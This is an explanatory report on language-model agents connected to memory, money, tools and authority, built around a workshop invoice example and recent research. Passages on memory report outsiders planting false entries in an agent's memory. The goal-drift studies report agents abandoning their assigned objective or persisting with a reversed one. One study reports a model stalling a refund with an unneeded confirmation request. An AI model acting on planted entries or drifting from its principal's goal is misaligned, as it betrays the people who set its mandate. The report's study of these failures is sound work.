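# AI systems with persistent memory, money, tools and institutional authority: are they a new kind of agent?

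## What a model is before it is connected, and what makes a system an agent

In the software industry, "AI agent" now means a system in which a trained neural network picks the next step of a task and ordinary programs carry it out. The network is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Developers can connect such a system to records that outlast a conversation, to a bank account, to tools that send emails or run machines, and to a role in which its decisions bind a company. In this report, an "embedded system" is a model with all four connections. Engineers use the same term differently, for a computer built into a device such as a washing machine.

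People often talk past each other about whether embedded systems are a new kind of agent or familiar automation with a better command of language, partly because the terms are unclear. "Agent" has at least five established meanings, from computer science, philosophy, cognitive science, law and economics. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) argues that applying the word to language-model products has worsened a long-standing disagreement about what it means. "New kind" is no clearer. It is also easy to credit the model at the centre of these systems with what its surroundings do, though the model does very little by itself.

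### The file and the call

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the simple processing units of a neural network. During training, an algorithm adjusts these connections when the network makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The developer then normally freezes the weights. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. It fits on a cheap external drive, but it does nothing until a computer runs it.

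To get anything out of the file, a program loads it onto suitable chips and feeds it text. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next:

P(next token | all tokens so far; θ)

where θ stands for the weights. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the output is complete. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give the example of the prompt "Elephants don't play", to which ChatGPT adds "chess". One run from an input to a finished output is a call.

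A call does not change the weights θ, so a second call starts from the same weights as the first, with no trace of it. This is why the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes such a model as a "stateless inference engine" (inference is the use of a model after its training). Anything that influences an output must therefore be either in the weights, where training put it, or in the text of that call.

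The context window is the limit on that text and the model's output combined. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's recent Claude models and 200,000 for the others. Accuracy and recall get worse as the text gets longer, so a big window helps less than its size suggests.

An instance is one running copy of a model, processing one stream of input. A firm can run forty instances from the same file, each on a different invoice, and none has information about the others unless a program passes it on.

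### One invoice through the loop

The scaffold is the ordinary software that feeds a model its input, carries out its tool calls and calls it again. Writers use the word differently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, separates a "harness", which runs the loop, from a "scaffold", which adds tools and memory. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for whatever assembles the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for whatever runs afterwards. Here, "scaffold" covers all of this software.

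Suppose a bookkeeper at a furniture workshop types a request to pay this morning's invoice from Harlow Timber if it matches the order. The scaffold combines standing instructions, descriptions of three tools and the bookkeeper's request into one long text. The instructions describe the workshop and require the owner's approval for any payment above €5,000. The tools search the mailbox, look up an order and send a payment. The scaffold sends the text to the model in the first call.

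The model returns a tool call, a few lines of structured text with the name of the mailbox tool and the search words "Harlow Timber". No search has happened yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The scaffold reads the lines, runs the search with the workshop's own password and finds an invoice for €3,180. It adds this result to the text and sends everything, including the original instructions, back to the model. The second call returns a request to look up the order, which the scaffold finds is also for €3,180. The third returns a payment request with an amount and an account number. If the programmer was careful, the scaffold compares the amount with the limit in ordinary code before it instructs the bank. The input to the fourth call includes the bank's confirmation, and the output is a sentence for the bookkeeper. The loop stops because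 this output contains no tool call.

Only a growing text connects the four calls. Deno's *anthropic tool use*, a worked example for programmers, fits the loop into a few lines of code, and the program resends the full conversation with each call because Anthropic's interface keeps none of it. If the opening text is 3,000 tokens and each round adds 1,000, the four calls take in 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 tokens, or 18,000 altogether. For n calls the total is 3,000n + 500n(n − 1), so the amount of text to process grows faster than the number of steps. Providers can keep repeated text ready and charge less for it, but the text still takes up space in the context window. The calls need not run on the same machine, or even on the same model. A scaffold could send the third call to a competitor's model, together with the text so far, and the work would continue.

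The bank's computers make the payment, relying on credentials that the scaffold holds. If the same model produced the same text in a chat window with no payment tool, the text would not trigger a payment.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* accordingly defines an agent at time t by its weights θ and its scaffold Σ, which jointly determine what it does. This is a problem for anyone who wants to study the weights alone. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers cannot simply infer an agent's behaviour from its model's answers to questions, because answering questions and acting as an agent differ in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. For example, a model might say in a survey that it would refuse a suspicious invoice, but it would be answering a short, clean question, whereas its input in the third call above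 was 5,000 tokens of instructions, email and order records.

A related point concerns rules. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) writes the state of a scaffold as

s = (C, M, π, D)

that is, the current context, the external memory, a set of policy flags and the documents that the system has retrieved. Of these only C, the context, reaches the model. The paper's example is an assistant whose identity includes a concern for privacy: the concern is active only when words about privacy appear in the context. Now suppose the workshop's owner mentions halfway through a long session that nothing should go to Harlow's old bank account. To stay within the window, the scaffold later replaces the early part of the conversation with a summary (Anthropic's term is compaction), and the summary leaves that remark out. The remark then has no effect on any later output, however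 clearly she put it. A check in ordinary code would have survived.

When the bookkeeper closes the session, the context is lost unless a program has saved it. The model's weights have not changed. The money has moved, the email is in the mailbox and the bank has a record, so the lasting effects of the work are all outside the model. If someone asks the next day whether the workshop has paid Harlow, a new session can rely only on what it can look up. Some scaffolds partly make up for this by keeping notes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a session can save notes on useful commands and mistakes to avoid, and the scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever limit comes first, into the next session's context. A text file loaded this way is about the simplest form of persistent memory.

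### What people mean by an agent

Russell and Norvig's AI textbook defines an agent most broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. A thermostat qualifies. So does the invoice system, whose sensor is the mailbox search and whose effector is the payment tool, but the file on the drive does not. Reid and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires a system to plan, act and observe the result in a repeating loop. Chess engines and self-driving cars meet this definition, but a single prompt and answer does not. Reid and colleagues think language-model agents differ from other agents in being general-purpose.

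Policy documents tend to add a condition about supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI agent as making plans, adapting over several steps and interacting with its environment "with little to no human oversight". Taken literally, this has the odd result that the invoice system is an agent while the owner is on holiday but stops being one when she approves each payment.

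Treating agency as a matter of degree avoids such sharp cutoffs. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe it as a profile across seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation (putting a value on the available options), decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch scores close to zero on all seven. A sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a place to anchor on a reef, scores low but not negligibly, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The invoice system would score fairly high on representation and planning. It can adjust to a failed search within a session, but it loses what it learned afterward unless a program saves it.

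According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we treat something as an agent when the easiest way to predict its behavior is to assume it has beliefs and desires and work out what it would do given them. He called this the intentional stance. Cats and countries qualify, and the invoice system easily does too. Anyone can predict the payment by supposing that the system "wants" to settle the bill and "believes" that the order matches, while nobody could predict it by doing calculations on billions of weights by hand.

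*AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further for a related class of systems, the characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Files record each character's plans and observations in plain language, and the surrounding program sets how the model uses them to produce the next action. The paper treats the beliefs and desires in these files as states that help determine what the system does, whereas Dennett needs them only as a convenient way of talking. A critic will deny that a line in a file is a desire, whatever role it plays. That dispute doesn't matter for the intentional stance, which requires only successful prediction, but this also makes the test so easy that a chess program passes it.

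By far the most demanding account is that of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, who start from living cells. They set three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. If an observer has to draw the line round it, something must first have marked off the observer, and the explanation never ends.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system adjusts the terms of its exchange with the environment, repeatedly though not constantly. A diver and a person who slips off a cliff fall in nearly the same way, but the diver's own muscles brought the fall about.
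- **Normativity.** The system regulates that exchange against a norm of its own, one that comes from what it needs in order to keep going.

A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor serves no norm, so it is not an action. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits by its own norms, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium that swims up a food gradient meets all three conditions. The definition requires a network of processes in which each depends on some other and supports some other, and any one would run down on its own. The network need not be metabolic. They call a frozen snapshot of such a network "a picture of a dead organization". That description fits the weights file fairly well, except that anyone with the right chips can start the file up again with nothing lost.

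Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models and find that a model is not the product of its own activity, is not even directly affected by that activity, generates no norms or goals, and is only partly the source of its interactions. They call it a "library-that-talks". The invoice system does somewhat better than a bare model on asymmetry, because each tool call changes what the next call takes in, but it does no better on normativity. Paying the wrong supplier is a failure by the workshop's standards, but it doesn't threaten anything the system needs to keep itself going. One could object that a bad enough record will get the system switched off, but Barandiaran and colleagues rule out systems that only satisfy standards from outside, and a system whose subscription somebody else may cancel seems to be one of them. The objection would be stronger for a system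 that had to pay its own bills.

Chai and Railton also observe that people mostly set the goals of current AI systems, but they take this to lower a system's agency profile, whereas the definition from Barandiaran and colleagues excludes such a system from being an agent at all. Barandiaran and colleagues offer theirs as a definition of minimal agency, however, and do not expect it to fit every legitimate use of the word.

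In law, an agent acts for a principal and can change the principal's legal position. When a workshop's purchasing manager signs an order, for example, the workshop owes the money. The role requires authority and, as the doctrine is usually stated, a person, but no particular intelligence. Economists use "agent" for any party that chooses among options according to its preferences, such as a household or a firm. They also use it in a sense closer to the lawyers', for a party who acts for a principal but has interests and information of its own. The problem is then how to keep the agent acting in the principal's interest. This usage comes from Stephen Ross's "The Economic Theory of Agency" (1973) and Michael Jensen and William Meckling's "Theory of the Firm" (1976). *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) cites both in its theory of AI agency.

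Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends on the definition. A bacterium is an agent in the biological sense but not in the legal one. A corporation can be a principal in law and a decision-maker in an economic model, though it has no identifiable body that perceives. The invoice system is an agent by the textbook definition and by the intentional stance, and an economist can model it as a decision-maker if its choices are consistent enough. It fails the test that Barandiaran and colleagues set. In the legal sense, it does the work of an agent, but it is unclear whether it has the status of one. People who disagree about whether it is "really" an agent or "just" a program may well agree on every fact about it.

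### Four features that can come apart

A coarser account of agency than these definitions makes it easier to see what each connection adds. Some AI safety researchers divide agency into four features: goals, or what the system acts to achieve; implementation capacity, the ability to act in the world; situational awareness, an understanding of the circumstances that matter for the goal; and planning capacity, the ability to choose actions that will serve the goal in those circumstances. A cat has all four, but separate parties can also supply them. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma, the doctor supplies the situational awareness, the planning and the ability to act, and takes the goal from what the patient would have wanted.

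In the invoice system, the goal came from the bookkeeper's sentence, the awareness from the mailbox and the order book, the planning capacity from the weights, and the implementation capacity from the payment tool. The scaffold linked these parts. The four connections of an embedded system fit the same scheme, though not one to one.

| Connection | Goals | Implementation capacity | Situational awareness | Planning capacity |
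|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Keeps a goal in force after the session in which someone set it | Almost none | A record of what happened before | Keeps unfinished plans and notes on failed ones |
| Money | None directly, though a need to earn can become a goal | Very flexible: it buys what others can do | Can buy information | Can buy advice or more computation |
| Tools | None | Particular actions, such as an email or a payment | Searches, databases, sensors | Calculators, simulations, calls to other models |
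| Delegated authority | A mandate that states what the office is for | Other people carry out its instructions | Access to reports and internal records | Staff who can plan on its behalf |

Every row has an entry in the planning column, but it is always secondary. Most of the planning capacity has to be in the weights already, and a model that plans poorly will mostly lose money if it is given a bank account. Reid and colleagues argue that a scaffold is necessary for a competent agent but not sufficient. They credit much of the recent improvement to targeted training, particularly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for outputs that a program can check. This training may also explain why such agents do best at software, where errors surface quickly, and worse at law or long-range planning.

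None of the connections creates goals from nothing either. Memory preserves goals and a mandate states them, but a person usually wrote them. The question is still unsettled, but developers may find it hard to train a model to be a strong general planner without also giving it some tendency towards goals. In that case, the "goals" entry for the model itself would not be empty.

The connections also differ in who can grant them. A programmer can add a tool, and it works whether or not anyone else approves. Delegated authority exists only to the extent that other people recognise it, and money is partly like that too, since a balance is useful only if someone will sell. Spending money makes it less clear where the system ends. If the invoice system hires a courier, it can be useful to describe the courier either as part of the system's implementation capacity or as a separate agent who made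 a trade. The connections depend on one another. For example, a system with authority but no memory could make a promise on Monday and have no record of it on Tuesday.

### What "qualitatively new" can mean

The claim that embedded systems are qualitatively new can mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to the others.

The simplest claim is that these AI systems have a property no earlier system had. An earlier system with the same property would disprove it, but whether one exists depends mostly on how finely the property is described. A detailed enough description makes every system new, since no earlier one paid the same invoice with the same weights, and a broad enough description makes none new, since thermostats also act on what they sense. Anyone who makes the claim therefore has to name the property and explain why it matters. Generality is the obvious candidate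 for distinguishing these systems from chess engines, but it doesn't distinguish them from bookkeepers, who have it too. A combination of old properties could still be new, but it would have to have some effect that the properties did not have separately.

A different claim is that there is a threshold past which the system behaves differently over time. This needs no new ingredient. In a nuclear chain reaction each generation of neutrons is k times the size of the one before, so that after n generations

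N(n) = N(0) · kⁿ

With k at 0.99, about one neutron in 23,000 is left after a thousand generations. With k at 1.01, there are about 21,000 for every one at the start. The material can be nearly the same in both cases, and the difference would be hard to notice in a single generation. For an embedded system, the equivalent of k might be the ratio of what it earns to what it costs to run, or of the rate at which it corrects errors to the rate at which it makes them. A list of a system's components can't show whether such a threshold exists, so the evidence has to come from watching systems over long periods.

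The remaining claim is that we need a different kind of explanation, or different law, to deal with such a system. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) argues that autonomous agents call for their own form of causal account, with actions in place of events, norms in place of laws and goals in place of equilibria. Physics can describe every movement of a bacterium without capturing the fact that it failed to find food. For an embedded system, the corresponding test is whether an account in terms of weights, context and scaffold code leaves out something we need to predict or correct the system.

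A technology can require new law even when its parts are familiar. Motor cars combined existing engines and wheels, but their speed and numbers made traffic codes necessary. A legislature may likewise have to create a new legal category for a machine that its engineers understand well, because the existing categories were written for people whom a court can question, fine or imprison.

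## Persistent memory

Suppose that the day after the payment, Harlow Timber offers the workshop 2% off any invoice paid within ten days. The workshop's system can use this offer in a later session only if a program saves it and copies it into the text of a later call.

### The memory cycle

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into formation, evolution and retrieval. In formation, a program selects what to keep. It can save the whole transcript or have a model pick out what may matter later, perhaps reducing forty lines of email to "Harlow Timber: 2% off if we pay within 10 days". According to *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for the unwanted effects of memory, ChatGPT may extract such notes at each turn of a conversation and Claude at the end of a session.

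Evolution fits the new note into the existing store. If the store already contains Harlow's old terms, the program has to overwrite them or keep both versions with dates. It may also merge duplicates and delete what seems useless. The store can be a text file, a database, a graph, or an index of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together.

Retrieval happens when a new request arrives. *PersistBench* writes the simplest arrangement as

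p = [M ‖ q]

where the prompt p is the full list of stored statements M followed by the user's query q. A bigger store needs a search, and then the note about the discount helps only if the search finds it. Either way the note reaches the model as a few more tokens in the context, in the same form as the bookkeeper's request.

Long sessions need a similar cycle. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes a supervising program that watches the token count. When the count passes 150,000, the program pauses the agent, copies out its context, has another model summarise it, puts the summary back and lets the agent resume. Waites tested this compaction with the threshold at zero, so that a single message triggered it, and then asked the agent whether it had experienced any. The agent said it had not, and explained the summary as a briefing from the start of the conversation.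 It answered correctly once Waites added a line with the number of compactions so far. How accurately such a system reports its own past depends on the records that the scaffold supplies.

### Events, facts, procedures and weights

A scaffold can store a record of events, such as the full transcript of the session in which Harlow made its offer, or just the fact of the discount. It can also store a procedure, such as a note to phone the supplier whenever a new account number appears, or a small program that compares invoices with orders. The transcript is long but complete. The fact is quick to look up but omits the circumstances, such as whether the offer covered hardwood. A procedure can do the most good for its length, but also the most harm if it is wrong, because the system will apply it to cases that nobody has looked at yet.

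All of these are text or code outside the model. The workshop's owner can read, correct or delete them, and a different model can use them. But learning can also change the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of how agents improve with experience, covers both routes in one equation:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the scaffold stores, e is new experience and U is the procedure that learns from it. When developers freeze the model, θ stays the same and the system learns only by changing s. Training on new experience changes θ, but it can overwrite what the network learned earlier, a problem researchers have known about since 1989.

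*RPMem* (2026) stores a user's information between sessions in learned parameters instead of text. On one benchmark, this raised the accuracy of five models by 6 to 20 percentage points over the better of two alternatives, giving the model no history or giving it the full history. The drawback is that nobody can remove an outdated fact, such as an old bank account, by deleting a line of text.

### A system with a history

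Without memory, an action depends on the present input x and the fixed weights:

a = π(x)

With memory, in a slightly simplified version of the formulation from Hu and colleagues, it depends on a stored state as well:

aₜ = π(xₜ, mₜ), where mₜ = R(Mₜ, xₜ) and Mₜ₊₁ = E(F(Mₜ, φₜ))

M is the whole memory store, and m is the part that retrieval (R) brings into the context. φ is what the step produced, such as tool results or a partial plan. Formation (F) and evolution (E) incorporate φ into the store. Each M is built from the previous one, so Mₜ can carry traces of every earlier step. As a result, two systems with identical weights but different pasts can respond differently to the same request.

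Ordinary accounting software fits these equations too. Its database is a stored state, and Friday's balance depends on Monday's entries, so having a history doesn't make an embedded system new. But in accounting software, a programmer decides in advance which line of code reads the field "amount due" and what happens to the number. A note in an agent's memory is a sentence, and the model evaluates on each call whether it is relevant to the task. "Harlow's driver can't get through the gate before nine" might change a delivery time, an apology or the choice of courier, though nobody programmed any of these effects, or it might change nothing.

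Stored state lets a system make a promise in one session and keep it in another. It also allows strategies that depend on what others did earlier. A buyer that pays a punctual supplier promptly and a late one late, which is roughly what game theorists call tit for tat, needs a record of the last delivery. A system that acts only on the present input can't do this, and a supplier who noticed could take advantage. The system's reputation depends partly on records kept by others, such as Harlow's own books, which show whether the workshop pays on time. But the system can protect that reputation only if it can look up what it promised.

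### How much memory helps

Du (2026) writes in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that memory turns "a stateless text generator into a genuinely adaptive agent". The equations allow for this, but they don't guarantee that the updates are good or that the model uses them.

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested something close to the Harlow case. In one session, a simulated user establishes a fact, such as an agreed refund, and tells the agent not to act on it yet. A later session calls for the action without repeating the fact, and a program checks whether the agent did it correctly. An automatic check confirms that the later session's input doesn't reveal the answer. Mishra and Mishra ran 23,440 sessions across customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In their pilot, agents without memory completed none of the tasks that depended on an earlier session,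 but 83 to 100% of the others. With memory, they completed 55 to 100% of the dependent tasks at the easiest level.

Results were less reliable when the user revised the fact in between. With memory that searched past sessions by embedding, success rates ranged from 30 to 95%, depending on the model and the domain. A search can return both the old refund and the new one without showing which is current. Memories that overwrite did better, with success rates of 80 to 100% for a summary that a model rewrote after every session and 70 to 100% for a store of separate facts. In the pilot, the search returned the correct latest value in 55 sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The scoring program sometimes missed the agent's use of the value, so the true share may be a bit higher. The users were scripted and the models were mostly older, but a check on the newer Claude Sonnet 5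 found the same pattern, with success rates of 75% for search and 100% for both overwriting memories.

*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests for this problem with its benchmark, Memora. A correct answer must draw on several sessions and avoid memory entries that later entries made invalid.

It is harder to show that agents learn on the job. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks from more than 50 professionals. Each task is a series of five assignments in the same role. In one task, an engineer's list of bug fixes for a chip design becomes the starting point for testing, then a security review and finally a notice to customers. An agent passes an assignment, and unlocks the next, only if it meets every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. The model's weights stay fixed, but notes and skills carry over from task to task. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42% of the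 600 assignments with one attempt at each, and 48% with feedback and a second attempt. It finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks.

In the version with feedback, the median system passed the first assignment in 62.5% of tasks and all five in 8.3%. A system that learned nothing and had a 62.5% chance of passing each assignment would pass all five in 9.5% of tasks (0.625⁵), so the median system's results look much like no learning. But the later assignments are harder, which could hide some improvement. Isolating the effect of memory would require repeating the run with the stored knowledge wiped before each task, a comparison that *Continual Learning Exam* proposes but does not report.

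Older benchmarks are even less informative. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) argues that agents often score well on them through short-term reasoning, and that the same agents frequently fail to adapt over long periods.

### How memories go bad

The simplest failure is lost detail, as with the owner's remark about Harlow's old bank account. Waites imagines a chatbot that gives betting tips to someone with a gambling problem because compaction kept four hours of talk about sport and dropped the mention of the problem. Waites proposes pinning important passages so that the scaffold copies them word for word through every compaction. A person or the agent must still recognise that a passage is important before compaction drops it.

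Repeatedly rewriting a memory can also make it worse than no memory at all. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 33 visual puzzles, each of which it could solve at least once in ten tries without memory. The model then worked through puzzles and their correct solutions, rewriting its notes on general lessons as it went. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten. After the tenth pass, the model failed 13 of the 33 puzzles on all ten tries.

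The solutions were correct, so bad experience can't explain this. On a smaller set of 19 puzzles, the model's notes did no harm when it wrote them in one go from the whole set, but a lot of harm when it updated them after every puzzle. Zhang and colleagues found that the model lumped unlike problems together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson held. They suggest that small errors then compounded because later rewrites drew on earlier mistakes.

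In another of their experiments, coding agents had full control over their own notes, including the power to delete them. Accuracy, in per cent, rose at first and then fell:

| Model | No memory | Peak with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them at the end. Keeping raw records of past attempts worked about as well as distilling lessons from them, and often better than forced rewriting, but raw records grow without limit.

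Outsiders can also plant false entries in an agent's memory. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to a popular open-source agent framework, warns that such entries can keep influencing an agent long after their original source has disappeared. Restarting the agent doesn't help, because it clears the context but reloads the memory.

Even a low error rate adds up if nothing removes the errors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each session has an independent 1% chance of writing a false entry and that nobody ever deletes one. The chance of at least one false entry after n sessions is

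1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each session has an independent 1% chance of adding a false entry to a system's memory, and false entries are never removed, the chance that the memory contains at least one is 63% after 100 sessions and over 99% after 500. A system without persistent memory would start its 500th session with no false entries.

Now let a review delete each false entry with probability r per session, and let each false entry give rise to an average of g new ones per session, because the system reads old notes when it writes new ones. The expected number of false entries B then follows

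Bₙ₊₁ = (1 + g − r)Bₙ + 0.01

If r is 10% and g is 5%, the expected number levels off at 0.01/(0.10 − 0.05), or 0.2. If g is greater than r, it grows without limit. So a modest change in how often someone checks the notes could determine whether the system stays usable over a year. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that g is above zero, at least for notes that a model keeps rewriting.

### Keeping a goal through a long run

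Memory can keep a system working toward a goal, but the record of what it has done can also lead it away from that goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, while emails and news stories pushed them the other way. The drift score is the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, for example, the drift score is 0.2.

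With a plain statement of the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. An emphatic instruction to pursue only that goal reduced drift significantly for all four models. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stuck to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Those were models from 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer ones, and all except the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. They then had the newer models continue, for ten steps, a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept drifting. Some other models identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

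In a further test, the earlier record was the models' own work, and Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the standing instructions with its opposite after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

Both studies kept the history in the context window, so they are more direct tests of long runs than of stored memory. But a scaffold that reloads an old transcript also puts the history in the model's context, much as in these studies. The size of the effect also depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues got different results in a simulated emergency room.

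### A new model with an old memory

OpenClaw lets an operator choose among models from several companies. In *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, Xu and Chen (2026) list session histories and identity settings among the data OpenClaw stores separately. The workshop's owner could therefore change the model and keep the system's name, notes, accounts and unfulfilled promises. At least one AI-run shop has kept trading through changes of model.

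Stored facts remain fairly usable after a change of model. In the main experiment by Mishra and Mishra, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the summaries and facts for every agent, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 used them successfully.

An agent may behave differently after its model is replaced, even if it keeps the same records. Mishra and Mishra also gave Claude Opus 4.8 complete transcripts of earlier sessions in which a customer had renegotiated a refund. It completed 75% of the tasks, while the three models in the main experiment had completed all of them. In the failures it quoted the right amount but asked for a supervisor's confirmation, on the grounds that the only evidence for the amount was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every task. Opus's caution could help the workshop when a customer is lying and be a nuisance when the customer is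 honest, but either way the workshop's refund policy would have changed even though its records had not.

The takeover experiment by Menon and colleagues shows that bad habits can carry over as well. Replacing a model that has drifted may not fix the problem if the new model reads the old one's transcripts.

Whether the system is still the same agent depends on what someone needs from it. Harlow has a promise of payment by Friday, and if the new model finds the promise in the records and pays, the change makes no difference to Harlow. But the change could matter to the owner if she allowed payments of up to €5,000 without her approval because she had watched the system make sensible decisions for six months. Those six months are evidence about the old model, and the new one would have the same authority without that track record. She could avoid this by storing the memory separately from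 the authority to pay, so that a new model gets the memory but doesn't automatically get the authority.

### Otto's notebook

If external records can be part of a mind, as Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind*, then an agent's memory store might be part of its mind rather than just something it uses. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and sets off too. We explain Inga's walk partly by her belief about the address, which she had even before she recalled it. Otto's notebook plays the role for him that memory plays for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also had the belief before he looked, and that it was in the notebook.

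Clark and Chalmers don't count the contents of every reference book as its owner's beliefs. Otto's notebook qualifies because it is always with him, he can easily get at the information, and he accepts what he reads without checking it. They tentatively add a fourth condition, that he consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past. Brie Gertler separates this argument about beliefs from a less contentious one about processing, in which a calculator that someone always wears and uses may be part of how that person thinks.

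Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that the argument wrongly infers constitution from coupling, since a notebook can be closely connected to a thinker without being part of the thinking. *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, a reply to them, quotes their joke that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. A defender can answer that no single neuron thinks this either, and that the question is whether the pencil is part of a larger system that does. But that answer requires a way to tell which systems think and where they end. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind and notes that Adams and Aizawa accept that it is logically possible but deny that it occurs.

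Some AI researchers apply the idea directly. *The Library Theorem* (2026) calls a model with an indexed file system "a different cognitive system", provided that the model consults the files instead of answering from its weights alone. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) argues that a store can serve as working memory only if access takes little time compared with a step of reasoning and the agent's loop is set up to consult it. Access takes about 100 microseconds for a store inside the agent's own process and about 110 milliseconds for one across a network, roughly a thousand times as long.

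Otto's automatic acceptance of his notes is the hardest condition to meet. Mishra and Mishra's agent left 25 of 55 correct entries unused, by their count, and Opus 4.8 treated some of its records as unproven claims. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes that people who use language models consult them rather than extend their minds with them, because users shouldn't accept the output unchecked. A system that accepted its notes as readily as Otto accepts his would come closest to having them as part of its mind, but it would also be the easiest to mislead with a planted entry.

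The argument also starts from a person who already has beliefs and desires. Whether a language model has any is disputed, so for an embedded system the argument can establish at most that if the model's processing counts as thinking, its records might be part of that thinking. This matters for where we draw the system's boundary, but anyone who only wants to predict the workshop's payments has to include the records whether or not they belong to a mind.

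The analogy with Otto is weakest when the workshop's owner replaces the model but keeps its stored memory. Otto remains the same person when he loses his notebook and starts another, so his case is little help in deciding whose memory it is once the model has changed.

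## Money: spending, earning and covering running costs

The payment to Harlow Timber went through because the scaffold held credentials for the workshop's bank account. An embedded system can also earn money if clients pay for its work. It may then cover some or all of its running costs, and some researchers think a system that does so is no longer ordinary software.

### One purchase, from mandate to refund

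Suppose the workshop's owner tells the system to order 200 drawer runners, each 450 millimetres long, for under €600. Her instruction is the mandate, which fixes what the system may buy and at what price. The price limit could be lost when the system's context is summarised, so it is safer to put it in the scaffold's code or with the card company, which can decline a charge. A limit on each payment is not enough, because a system that may pay up to €5,000 without approval could make ten such payments in a day and spend €50,000. Capping the weekly total would prevent this, as would giving the system an account with only a few hundred euros in it.

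The system then needs a way to pay. Payment methods differ in who can open an account and what happens when a purchase goes wrong.

| | Company card | Bank account | Cryptographic wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open one | A customer whose identity the issuer has checked | A customer whose identity the bank has checked | Anyone who can generate a secret key |
| Where a spending limit can sit | With the issuer | With the bank or in the scaffold | In the scaffold, in the wallet's own code, or in how much someone pays in |
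| How the buyer gets money back | The issuer can reverse the charge after a dispute | The bank can ask the recipient's bank to return it | The recipient has to send it back |

The bank checked the identity of the workshop and its owner when they became customers. The system has no identity papers, so it pays in the workshop's name. A seller can't tell whether the system, the owner or a thief using a program entered the card number, which is one reason online shops often block automated buyers.

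Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, tries to show the seller and the bank that a real customer is behind an automated purchase. The version Google published in 2025 uses three signed records. The first contains the customer's request and limits, the second lists the exact goods and their price, and the third shows the bank or card network that an agent took part. Each record is signed with a secret key, and the signature check fails if anyone has since altered the record.

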